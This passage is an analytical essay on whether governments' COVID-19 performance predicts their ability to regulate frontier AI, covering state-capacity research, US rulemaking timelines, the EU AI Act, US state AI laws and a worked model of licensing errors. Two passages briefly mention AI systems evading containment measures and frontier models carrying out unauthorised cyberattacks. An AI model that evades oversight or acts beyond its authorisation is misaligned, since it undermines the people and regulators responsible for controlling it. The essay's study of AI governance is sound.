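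One of their checks avoids this problem by using a task that other researchers had observed directly. Those researchers posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal services to return them. About 60 percent came back, after about 228 days on average. Among countries with similar incomes, one extra point of state capacity, or roughly one standard deviation, was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and a wait about 69 days shorter. So general capacity, measured from taxes, soldiers and statistics, does predict how well a post office handles mail, but capacity and income together left more than half of the variation in return rates unexplained.

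A correlation of 0.4 or 0.6 from such data should not be applied directly to the US or British government. The sample runs from Singapore to Somalia, and a comparison that wide makes general competence look very important. Most of the governments that matter for frontier AI are near the top of that range. If r is 0.6 across all countries, it drops to about 0.27 in a group where general competence has half the standard deviation and task-specific differences are just as large.

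A correlation also doesn't show whether governments do better at one task than at another. Every government might be better at running a central bank than at repairing roads, and the correlation could still be perfect if countries ranked in the same order on both. So if governments generally handle slow legal work better than emergencies, the correlation won't show it. That difference would instead affect how high AI governance has to score relative to governments' normal performance on such work.

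### Evidence from inside governments

Comparing agencies within a country addresses the question more directly. In *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem*, Gingerich (2012) surveyed about 2,860 public employees in Bolivia, Brazil and Chile, which have very different reputations for administrative quality. The employees worked in 30 institutions, including central banks, tax and customs services, financial regulators, road agencies and land-reform institutes.

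Gingerich found that differences between agencies within a country were often much larger than differences between the three countries' public sectors as a whole. That could be true even if r were high, since central banks might do well everywhere and road agencies badly everywhere. But he also found that a country's overall reputation is a poor guide to how its agencies compare with agencies doing the same job elsewhere. Knowing that Chile's state is better regarded than Bolivia's, for example, doesn't help much in judging whether its customs service is better. This is direct evidence against a high r, although three countries are a small sample and employees' answers about their workplaces are an indirect measure of what those workplaces achieve.

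Brazil has attracted particular attention because observers have long described its state as a few islands of excellence in a sea of patronage. *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State* (Bersch, Praça and Taylor, 2017) maps the federal agencies using records on more than 326,000 civil servants. Taylor's slides, *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, describe a measure of capacity that combines the share of staff in core or expert careers, how long people stay in the civil service, how many are on loan from other agencies, and average pay. A separate measure of political autonomy matches personnel files with electoral-court records of party membership. The two measures were only weakly correlated, so an agency could have skilled staff without being free of party influence, or the reverse.

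In a summary for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, the three researchers reported that the central bank, the foreign ministry and the securities commission had well-paid career staff and little interference from political parties. They described the ministries for cities and for sports, and the national infrastructure department, as lacking both capacity and autonomy, although these answered to the same president and Congress as the other three.

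Capacity in this sense describes the people an agency employs, not how well it does its job. The researchers compared it with one outcome, reports of corruption in the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* over ten years. An increase in capacity equal to the gap between a weak educational research foundation and the strong anti-corruption office was associated with half as many corruption reports. This is a partial check because newspapers report only the corruption that journalists find.

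The variation may also be smaller in countries where parties have less control over appointments than they do in Brazil. But there was variation in the United States in 2020 too, where one department was involved in both the failures on tests and the success on vaccines.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Another test is whether experts' ratings of a government's capacity predicted its performance on the task they rated. Two sets of ratings predate the pandemic. The Global Health Security Index scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review that the World Health Organization set up after the West African Ebola epidemic.

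*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using modelled estimates of infections and deaths that correct for under-reporting. To estimate how each country would have fared under globally average conditions, it adjusted infection rates for factors such as income, population density and season. It also adjusted the share of infected people who died for age, smoking and other health risks. It then checked whether 12 preparedness measures, seven measures of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions explained the remaining differences between countries.

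The preparedness measures had no meaningful association with infections or with the risk of death once infected. Infections were lower, however, where people trusted the government and each other, and where there was less corruption. If the link is causal, which the study could not establish, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut global infections by about 40 percent. Doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13 percent.

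This appears to count against the view that general competence decides outcomes, since even ratings designed for pandemics did not predict performance in one. But it also weakens the other side's premise. If measured capacity is so weakly related to infections and deaths, then high numbers of either are weak evidence of low capacity, and a score of −1.5 inferred from a death toll could be far off. Bollyky and colleagues left unexplained most of the variation in infection rates and about 44 percent of the variation in the risk of death.

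Later work suggests that measurement partly explains why preparedness ratings did not predict fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) covers deaths up to 1 July 2020. It reports that the two ratings agreed closely with each other (r = 0.82) but correlated only weakly with deaths per million people (0.31 and 0.37), with higher-rated countries tending to have more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the major EU countries over a longer period. Better-prepared countries had higher death rates early on, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.55.

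*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributed much of the early pattern to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started sooner. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) reported that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully, which made their outcomes look worse than they were. After correcting for this and for age, the paper found lower death rates in the better-prepared countries.

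*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares preparedness scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above what earlier trends would predict, in 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all the countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the association was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies had both higher scores, about 58 against 47 on average, and fewer excess deaths, so the result for all countries mostly reflected the gap between the two groups.

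Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the weaker result does not prove that preparedness is useless among similar countries. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if general competence distinguishes rich states from poor ones better than it distinguishes rich states from one another. Among capable governments, the correlation between performance on two loosely related tasks seems more likely to be near 0.3 than 0.7. This is a judgement, because none of this research followed the same governments through an emergency and then through years of rule-writing. The correlation should be higher between authorising tests and licensing AI models, which are similar tasks, than between making test kits and licensing AI models.

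### Reasons to think AI is harder

Even if the correlation is weak, the outlook could still be poor, because AI governance may require an exceptional performance. Participants argued about this under Christiano's 2022 post. One found some hope in how much early responses to COVID-19 varied, from highly incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan. Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland also did mostly sensible things at first. The participant estimated that a good early response was only one or two standard deviations better than the typical one, so failure was not inevitable. In the model above, that corresponds to a required score between +1, which 16 percent of governments would reach, and +2, which 2 percent would reach.

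The reply was that AI would demand more than COVID-19 did, for several reasons.

People can more easily picture how a virus harms them and what might stop it than how an AI system might do the same, and they had experience of earlier pandemics, including SARS. The more hopeful participant doubted that intuition had helped much. People were only mildly confused about how infection works, but many were badly confused about exponential growth. This participant had helped make an educational game about it, and some policymakers said the game finally made them understand, a year into the pandemic. That makes the difference between the two problems smaller, but it is hardly encouraging about AI, where progress can also be fast and people disagree about how harm would occur.

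During the pandemic, a government could have given everyone high-quality masks and closed its borders. The sceptic thought comparable protection against AI would be far more expensive. Yudkowsky saw a valid argument that a narrow supply chain for AI chips could make AI easier to control, much as the difficulty of obtaining uranium and building centrifuges helped control nuclear weapons. But he listed differences from nuclear weapons that favour pessimism: AI produces wealth as it becomes more powerful, better software can reduce the hardware it needs, and nobody knows in advance which step will be catastrophic.

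Unlike the COVID-19 virus, an advanced AI system might plan ways around the measures meant to contain it. The thread has no direct answer to this objection. A partial answer is that the virus also changed under pressure, and the Alpha and Delta variants forced governments to revise their plans, though evolution has no foresight. Rulemaking, licensing and export control act mainly on companies and foreign states, and regulators have long experience with their attempts to get around the rules. Regulators have no comparable experience with a product that itself tries to evade them, so the objection becomes more important as AI systems become more capable.

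The last reason concerns values. The sceptic expected AI to raise every kind of political disagreement that COVID-19 raised, plus others, such as how to weigh very long-term benefits against present costs, whether AI systems deserve rights, and who should control them. A society would eventually have to face these questions, but not every regulator must. For example, an office can decide whether a company may export a chip without settling whether AI systems are conscious.

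The hopeful participant, however, pointed out that COVID-19 killed people and ruined businesses but did not threaten states, and some states gained power during it. In some scenarios AI would visibly threaten states, which could make governments act more urgently. The participant also observed that a typical government facing a new crisis copies what another government has done. Copying makes governments succeed and fail together more than they do in the model, so an early example could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on whether it was a good one.

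This participant listed the factors that had seemed to make the difference in 2020. Only one, experience with SARS, was irrelevant to AI. Two could be better next time: technological capacity, and having someone who understands the problem well advise politicians when they panic. Trust in institutions and a government's ability to do many things quickly could be better or worse. The sceptic worried that most governments would lack whatever had helped the successful ones.

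Reasons for thinking AI is harder to govern belong in the required score and are not evidence about r. Keeping the two apart prevents double counting, in which someone uses COVID-19 both as proof of incompetence and as evidence that the task is beyond governments. If success on AI needs a score of +2, the chance was already about 2 percent before the pandemic, and COVID-19 adds little to pessimism based on the problem's difficulty. The commenter who defended Soares came close to making this point by calling the claim overdetermined. But the required score can differ between instruments. Getting every major power to halt AI development may well require an unprecedented performance, while many ordinary agencies in other fields already check licence applications competently.

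## Does slower rulemaking avoid the failures of emergency response?

Governments made many of their worst mistakes in the pandemic because they had only days or weeks to act. Agencies usually take months or years to write a rule, so they should have time to gather evidence and correct errors. Shah relied on this difference in his 2020 reply to Krakovna, where he argued that a slow takeoff would give governments years to decide. He estimated that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but he thought it would be more than fast enough for AI.

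But he saw a drawback. The pandemic pushed governments into a crisis mode in which they decided quickly, and AI may never do that. Warning signs could lead governments to take some action on AI but none against the risk of catastrophe.

Shah also argued that AI problems are easier to prevent. Once a dangerous virus is spreading, governments can only limit the damage, but a developer can find a fault in an AI system before releasing it. He hoped people would learn from the failures of weaker systems and never deploy the dangerous ones. He would himself be pretty pessimistic about a plan to notice failures in powerful systems and then mobilise institutions quickly.

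Krakovna answered that governments can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by tightening safety in laboratories. Shah agreed that this would make pandemics rarer but said it could not eliminate them. He was also unsure whether governments had done badly at prevention, given what people knew before 2020.

Krakovna gave a stronger answer to another participant, who thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff. She said the response in 2020 was most like an AI takeoff lasting months, and that the right comparison for a slow takeoff was how ready governments were before 2020. By then governments had had years of warning from SARS, swine flu and Ebola, and extra time doesn't help a government that doesn't use it to prepare.

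Shah had first argued that COVID-19 raised new problems, whereas the underlying causes of misalignment would probably stay much the same as AI systems improved. In earlier epidemics, for example, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease. After another participant objected, he conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already knew about, so novelty alone could not explain their failures. He stood by his points about time and prevention.

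The same participant suggested that an AI regulator might behave like the FDA and use the one tool it knew to justify its existence. Shah thought institutions might also try some terrible policies, notice the problem and fix them. His optimism about slow institutions depends on this kind of correction, and by the end of 2026 there were several attempts at AI rules to check it against.

### How an American agency makes a rule

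The normal American procedure, which lawyers call notice and comment, has five steps.

1. **Statute.** Congress passes a law that gives an agency power over some subject. Without one, the agency cannot make binding rules about it.
2. **Proposal.** The agency collects evidence, drafts the rule and publishes it with an explanation of its legal basis. If the rule will affect the economy by $100 million or more, a White House office also reviews it, along with an analysis of its costs and benefits.
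3. **Comments.** Anyone may respond in writing. AI Analytics, a technical-writing site, gives 30 days as the minimum and 60 to 90 as normal for significant rules.
4. **Final rule.** The agency must consider the comments and justify the final text in light of them, though it doesn't have to do what any commenter wants. Justia's *Notice and Comment* adds that strong opposition may lead an agency to change the proposal substantially and start again with a new notice.
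5. **Court review.** If someone sues, a court can strike the rule down because the agency went beyond its statute, ignored a significant comment or failed to give adequate reasons.

Writing binding rules requires people who can draft duties that engineers and lawyers will read the same way, weigh contested technical evidence, and build a written record that will hold up in court. The CDC's laboratory scientists needed none of these skills to make test kits. The FDA needed to draft clearly and weigh evidence, but it could revise its application templates as it went along. An agency that revised a binding rule would have to repeat much of the procedure each time.

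The pandemic tested whether emergency rules could survive litigation. In November 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered large employers to require vaccination or regular testing, without first taking public comments. The Supreme Court blocked the order in January 2022 because OSHA's statute covers workplace hazards and not public health in general. On the same day, it let the government enforce another agency's vaccination rule for health workers, which had also been issued without waiting for comments. The clearest difference between the two cases was in the statutes, so an agency that tries to regulate frontier AI under an old law written for something else could have trouble in court.

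Rushing the comment stage can also lead to lawsuits. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed many important financial rules with short comment periods. The industry complained that it had too little time to analyse them, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits against one rule argued that its comment period was unlawfully short.

### How long the procedure takes

Published estimates range from about six months to several years, partly because researchers start the clock at different points.

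The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. The median time from a rule's first appearance in the government's public list of planned rules to its final publication was 401 days. About 46 percent took less than a year, but 34 rules took between five and ten years and six took more than ten. Times varied greatly by agency. The office that runs the public health-insurance programmes typically needed just over a year, and the air-pollution office about two and a half. OSHA finished only four major rules in the period, and they took a decade on average.

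Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that rulemaking took longer. Its study put the average for an economically significant rule at about two and a half years, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a few very slow rules raise an average considerably but barely affect a median. Both organisations also have a position to defend, since Cato's analysts think there are too few obstacles to new rules and Public Citizen wants agencies to act faster.

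The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes research by Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee that found rulemaking took a median of only twelve months. FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity* gives a median of 168 days for 100 recent rules, but it counts from the published proposal and covers only two years of activity, which probably leaves out many slow rules.

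The causes of slow rulemaking are harder to establish. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that economically significant rules took an average of 4.4 years when the agency first published an advance notice asking for ideas, twice as long as those without one. The Regulatory Review found that rules with extended comment periods took almost twice as long as others. Neither comparison shows that consultation causes the delay, since agencies probably consult most on the rules that are hardest to write.

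Political priority seems to matter a great deal to how quickly rules are finished. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under its new laws on banking and health insurance. An administration that cared as much about AI could probably finish a rule in a year or so, if it had a statute to work from. But Cato's analysts warn that rushed rules come with poorer analysis.

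All these figures leave out the years before a statute exists and the lawsuits after a rule is final. The Regulatory Review's researchers also removed rules that agencies withdrew. The averages therefore describe rules that succeeded and don't show how often attempts at rulemaking fail.

### Counting the delay in doublings

A virus spreads faster than AI improves, so the length of a delay in months is a poor way to compare the two. It helps to count how many times infections double during a two-month delay in pandemic response, and how many times AI capabilities double during eighteen months of rulemaking.

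If infections double every three days when nothing slows the spread, they double about 20 times in two months, which multiplies them by roughly a million. For AI, recent estimates suggest that the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles in close to four months. At a doubling time of four months, task length doubles 4.5 times while an 18-month rule is being made, growing to about 23 times its starting value. A government would have to delay for six years and eight months before task length doubled 20 times.

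| Delay | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Two months of unchecked spread of a virus | 20 | about 1,000,000 times |
| 401-day AI rule (Cato's median) | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| 18-month AI rule | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 30-month AI rule (Public Citizen's average) | 7.5 | about 180 times |

On this measure, Shah was right that AI allows more time. Even one week in March 2020 was long enough for 2.3 doublings, which would take more than nine months for AI.

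But harm tracks AI capability less closely than it tracks infections. Each new infection makes somebody ill or puts them at risk, so the damage grows roughly in step with the number of infections until people change their behaviour or run out of others to infect. An AI system that can work on its own for 23 times as long may do no extra harm, or it may have crossed a threshold beyond which one accident is a catastrophe, and the number of doublings doesn't show which.

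Delay can also leave an AI rule describing systems that nobody builds any more, whereas a late lockdown still works on the virus it was meant for. Drafters can reduce that problem by requiring companies to assess whatever they build next, but somebody then has to check the assessments.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the stages in which its rules apply. Bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and duties on companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission could not fine those companies until 2 August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

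The long negotiation over the AI Act gave the EU time to correct one large omission. The Commission's proposal, written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, included no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them before agreeing on a text in December 2023. If the EU had passed the proposal quickly, it would have had to amend the law almost at once to cover the systems that now cause the most concern.

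Enforcement started promptly once the powers existed. The EU AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also covers an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

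The EU did much worse with its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or run medical devices. These duties are not mainly about frontier AI, but they show what happened when a government had years to prepare. They were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* recounts that the Commission published a package of changes on 19 November 2025, and that the part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. That part postponed the duties to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

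The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and so were member states' arrangements for supervising companies and checking products. This work was mostly coordination, and the responsible bodies did not finish it even though they had two years, a known deadline and no emergency.

The postponement also has a permanent effect, because systems that companies put on the market before the new dates generally fall under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission had wanted the start of the duties to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates at least prevent late standards from automatically delaying the duties.

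The package also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, a problem that had grown since the EU adopted the original text. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support that understanding. The EU explained that the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones, so this change could be either a correction or a concession.

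### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from frontier AI developers. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule for this on 11 September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Developers would have had to report on their largest models' training, safety test results, and protection against theft.

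This was a modest rule that would only have required information to be reported. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, because Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the proposal. A final rule issued at FR Tracker's median pace of 168 days would have come after the revocation. No final rule appears to have followed by December 2026.

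A finished rule would have been harder to undo. The new administration would normally have had to repeal it through notice and comment, although Congress can also overturn recent rules by a simple vote. In this case the slow procedure corrected nothing and left the rule unfinished when an election changed who was in charge.

(Export controls usually follow a faster procedure, under which a rule can take effect before anyone has commented on it.)

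### California and New York

California's first attempt, the bill SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable if they failed to take reasonable care and caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

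*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes the best case for the lighter law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who act too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by requiring companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. On this view, the year between the veto and the signature produced a better-designed law. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

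The same year also gave companies more time to lobby. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. In a later investigation, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who could claim whistleblower protections. The final text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may get less protection, which is hard to explain as a response to better evidence.

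New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with duties closer to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But New York kept a stricter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

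New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. Preparations seem to be on schedule. By late November 2026, the state had opened its registration portal and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York may have avoided the EU's trouble partly because companies can publish safety frameworks without waiting for a committee to agree on technical standards.

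### Correction or dilution

The times in the table run from each measure's first formal proposal to the date its duties became, or will become, enforceable. The doublings assume the four-month rate throughout, but AI improved more slowly in 2021 and 2022, so the European figures are too high.

| Measure | First proposed | Enforceable | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 16 |
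| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 20 |
| US Commerce reporting rule | September 2024 | No final rule | – | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 5.5 |

California's SB 53 was the fastest of these laws to pass, although its count excludes the earlier bill that was vetoed. For most high-risk uses in Europe, the wait spans about as many doublings as the two months that Shah considered too slow for COVID-19.

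Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposed American rules with their final versions, sentence by sentence. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 survived with changes, and the final rules added about 6,700 new ones. Some of the obligations that seemed to disappear must have been reworded in ways the matching method missed. But even if every new obligation replaced a missing one, about half of the missing ones would not have been replaced.

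By these counts, rules commonly shrink between proposal and publication, but the counts don't measure whether the lost obligations were any good, so we can't use them to tell correction from dilution. The AI laws followed a similar pattern. Europe's added duties on general-purpose models and its ban on fake sexual images are clear corrections, and California's emphasis on evidence may be another. But in both American states, the enacted law required less of companies than the legislature's earlier version, and the federal rule never took effect.

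Slower rulemaking avoids the kind of failure that spoiled the CDC's test kits, because regulators can check a rule before issuing it. It protects much less against the late decisions that Hallett criticised in Britain. It also gives lobbyists time to organise and makes it more likely that an election will come before a rule is finished. A two-month emergency largely avoids both risks. So far, extra time has improved what AI rules cover more than how much they require.

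Shah's fear that nothing would ever force a decision now looks somewhat too pessimistic, at least in California. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out parts of two new laws on AI auditors about a year early, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Two months later the state published proposals for stronger safety legislation, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). The proposals include standards for developers, continuing oversight and ways for the state to respond to an emergency, but the legislature has not yet passed them.

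## What would licensing demand of a regulator?

A licensing office has to judge whether each particular system is safe enough, whereas a general rule covers every company at once. The AI laws passed so far have mostly not required regulators to make such judgments.

### How a licence works

Drug approval is the usual model for licensing, because regulators have decades of experience with it. In the United States, a company must notify the FDA before first testing a new drug in humans, and may not sell it until the FDA approves it. A product counts as a drug mainly because of the use its maker intends.

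A frontier model has no single intended use, so a licensing law needs a trigger other than intended use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed case for licensing, two months after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate. The paper points out that nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous. Regulators could start with models trained on a very large amount of computing power and refine the definition later, since better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power.

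Next the applicant submits evidence. A drug company tests its product on animals and then on people, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company runs and pays for the trials. The FDA comments on their design, inspects the sites and reanalyses the data, but it seldom tests the drug itself. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and whether people can control it. Outside experts would then examine the model.

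The FDA can approve a drug, refuse it, or approve it with restrictions on its use. Similarly, Anderljung and colleagues expected release with extra safeguards to be the right decision for many models. The FDA aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review. At the four-month doubling time used in the previous section, ten months is 2.5 doublings, so the newest systems could handle tasks almost six times as long by the time a company got its decision. An AI regulator would probably have to decide within weeks, so licensing would lose much of the extra time that makes rulemaking easier than pandemic response.

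After a drug is approved, its maker must report serious side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it too. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, other people have copies that nobody can recall, so the regulator's only chance to stop the release is before it happens.

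The drug model also fits badly because an AI system can do damage before anyone sells it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. A licence that covered only public release would not address this danger. Anderljung and colleagues therefore raised the possibility of licensing development as well as deployment. They presented licensing as one option among several, and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

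### False approvals and false refusals

A regulator makes a false approval when it allows something dangerous, and a false refusal when it blocks something safe or needlessly delays it.

Critics of health regulators in the pandemic mostly complained about false refusals and delay. In the discussion under Krakovna's 2020 essay, for example, one participant's list of institutional failures began with the FDA hampering efforts to expand testing. The AI-risk researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, noted that many people died while COVID-19 vaccines went through full trials. She also wrote that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. (The FDA made the opposite error too, when it let companies sell antibody tests without review.)

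It can be hard to tell whether a regulator was wrong to refuse a product. In 2021 Denmark and several other European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over reports of blood clots, and some critics called this absurd because they did not believe the clots were real. The vaccine did cause clots in rare cases. Denmark had other vaccines, and its officials calculated that using those was the better choice. A country with a severe epidemic and no alternative could reasonably have kept using AstraZeneca.

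An AI licence is mainly meant to prevent a regulator from approving dangerous models, so a bias towards caution that did harm in 2020 might do good here. In early 2020, infections spread undetected every week without a working test, whereas the FDA could take a bad test off the market. If a regulator holds back a safe AI model for three months, the public loses three months of its benefits, but approving a dangerous one may do irreversible harm.

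Refusing a licence to a safe AI system still does harm, because people may lose benefits such as medical research or better defences against hackers. Grace also lists an objection that she attributes to the essayist Scott Alexander, that slowing AI in one country mostly holds back the more careful companies and lets reckless ones elsewhere develop advanced AI first.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator gives every AI system a safety test and approves any that score above a pass mark. Safe systems' scores are normally distributed around +1 and dangerous systems' scores around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1.

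With a pass mark of 0, the regulator approves 16 percent of the dangerous systems and refuses 16 percent of the safe ones. If it raises the mark to +1, it approves about 2 percent of the dangerous systems but refuses half of the safe ones. It can reduce both errors at once only if the test improves.

| Standard deviation of the test | Pass mark | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems refused |
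|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | +1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | +1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | +3 | 2% | 84% |

With a standard deviation of 2, a pass mark of +1 still lets through 16 percent of dangerous systems. A cautious regulator with this poor test wrongly approves as many dangerous systems as a neutral regulator with the better test, and refuses about three times as many safe systems.

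The best pass mark depends on how much harm each error does. Let K = (harm from a false approval × share of applicants that are dangerous) ÷ (harm from a false refusal × share that are safe). Raising the best mark slightly would prevent as much harm from false approvals as it would add from false refusals. In this example, the best mark is (s² ÷ 2) × ln K, where s is the standard deviation of the test.

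With the better test, +1 is the best mark when K is about 7.4. If one applicant in ten is dangerous, that value of K means a false approval does about 67 times as much harm as a false refusal. With the same ratio of harms and a standard deviation of 2, the best mark rises to +4. The regulator would then approve fewer than 1 percent of dangerous systems but refuse 93 percent of safe ones. So a regulator that takes catastrophe seriously and has only a poor test ends up imposing something close to a ban. Some people would welcome that, but a government that had promised companies a workable approval process would come under heavy pressure to lower the mark.

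### Would an AI regulator be cautious?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance at OpenAI, disagreed about the lesson of the pandemic. Yudkowsky saw COVID-19 as an example of general government failure. Ngo thought it also showed something more specific, people's wariness of new technology. He argued that strong forces oppose technological progress and have held back even economically and strategically important technologies, including nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering. If the same forces act against AI, governments might restrict it without being especially competent.

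Yudkowsky thought Ngo was searching for the one abstract description of a massive failure that implied governments would do the right thing next time. Ngo replied that this was not his main prediction, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be selecting the pessimistic interpretations.

A reader then objected that if resistance to technology were that powerful, gain-of-function research would not exist. Ngo answered that he did not expect such resistance to stop every technology, or even the most harmful ones. If the opponents of progress were even approximately rational, he wrote, banning this research would be one of their main priorities. He added that they had once managed a ban but it did not last. (The US government paused funding for some of the research from 2014 to 2017.)

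At first, what happened after the pandemic began supported the objection. In the follow-up to *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna knew of no significant new initiative to ban gain-of-function research, even though a laboratory accident might have caused COVID-19. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, so the resistance had some effect after five years.

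Grace's essay supports Ngo's broader claim. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning, and concludes that people commonly slow technologies out of what is probably excessive caution. But most of her examples are products or procedures that the public would encounter directly, while gain-of-function research takes place in laboratories that few people think about. A commenter in a later forum discussion offered another explanation, which is that governments rely on experts in the field to judge whether the research is safe, and those experts' careers depend on it continuing.

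Both explanations are worrying for AI. Public wariness could help a regulator refuse a model that the public would use, but it could do little about a system that a company uses only internally. And many of the people best able to assess frontier models work for the companies that build them.

The worked example also shows a limit of Ngo's account. Wariness that is unrelated to a system's danger raises the pass mark without improving the test. It could slow AI development, which is valuable if the extra time leads to better tests, but it wouldn't help a regulator identify the dangerous systems.

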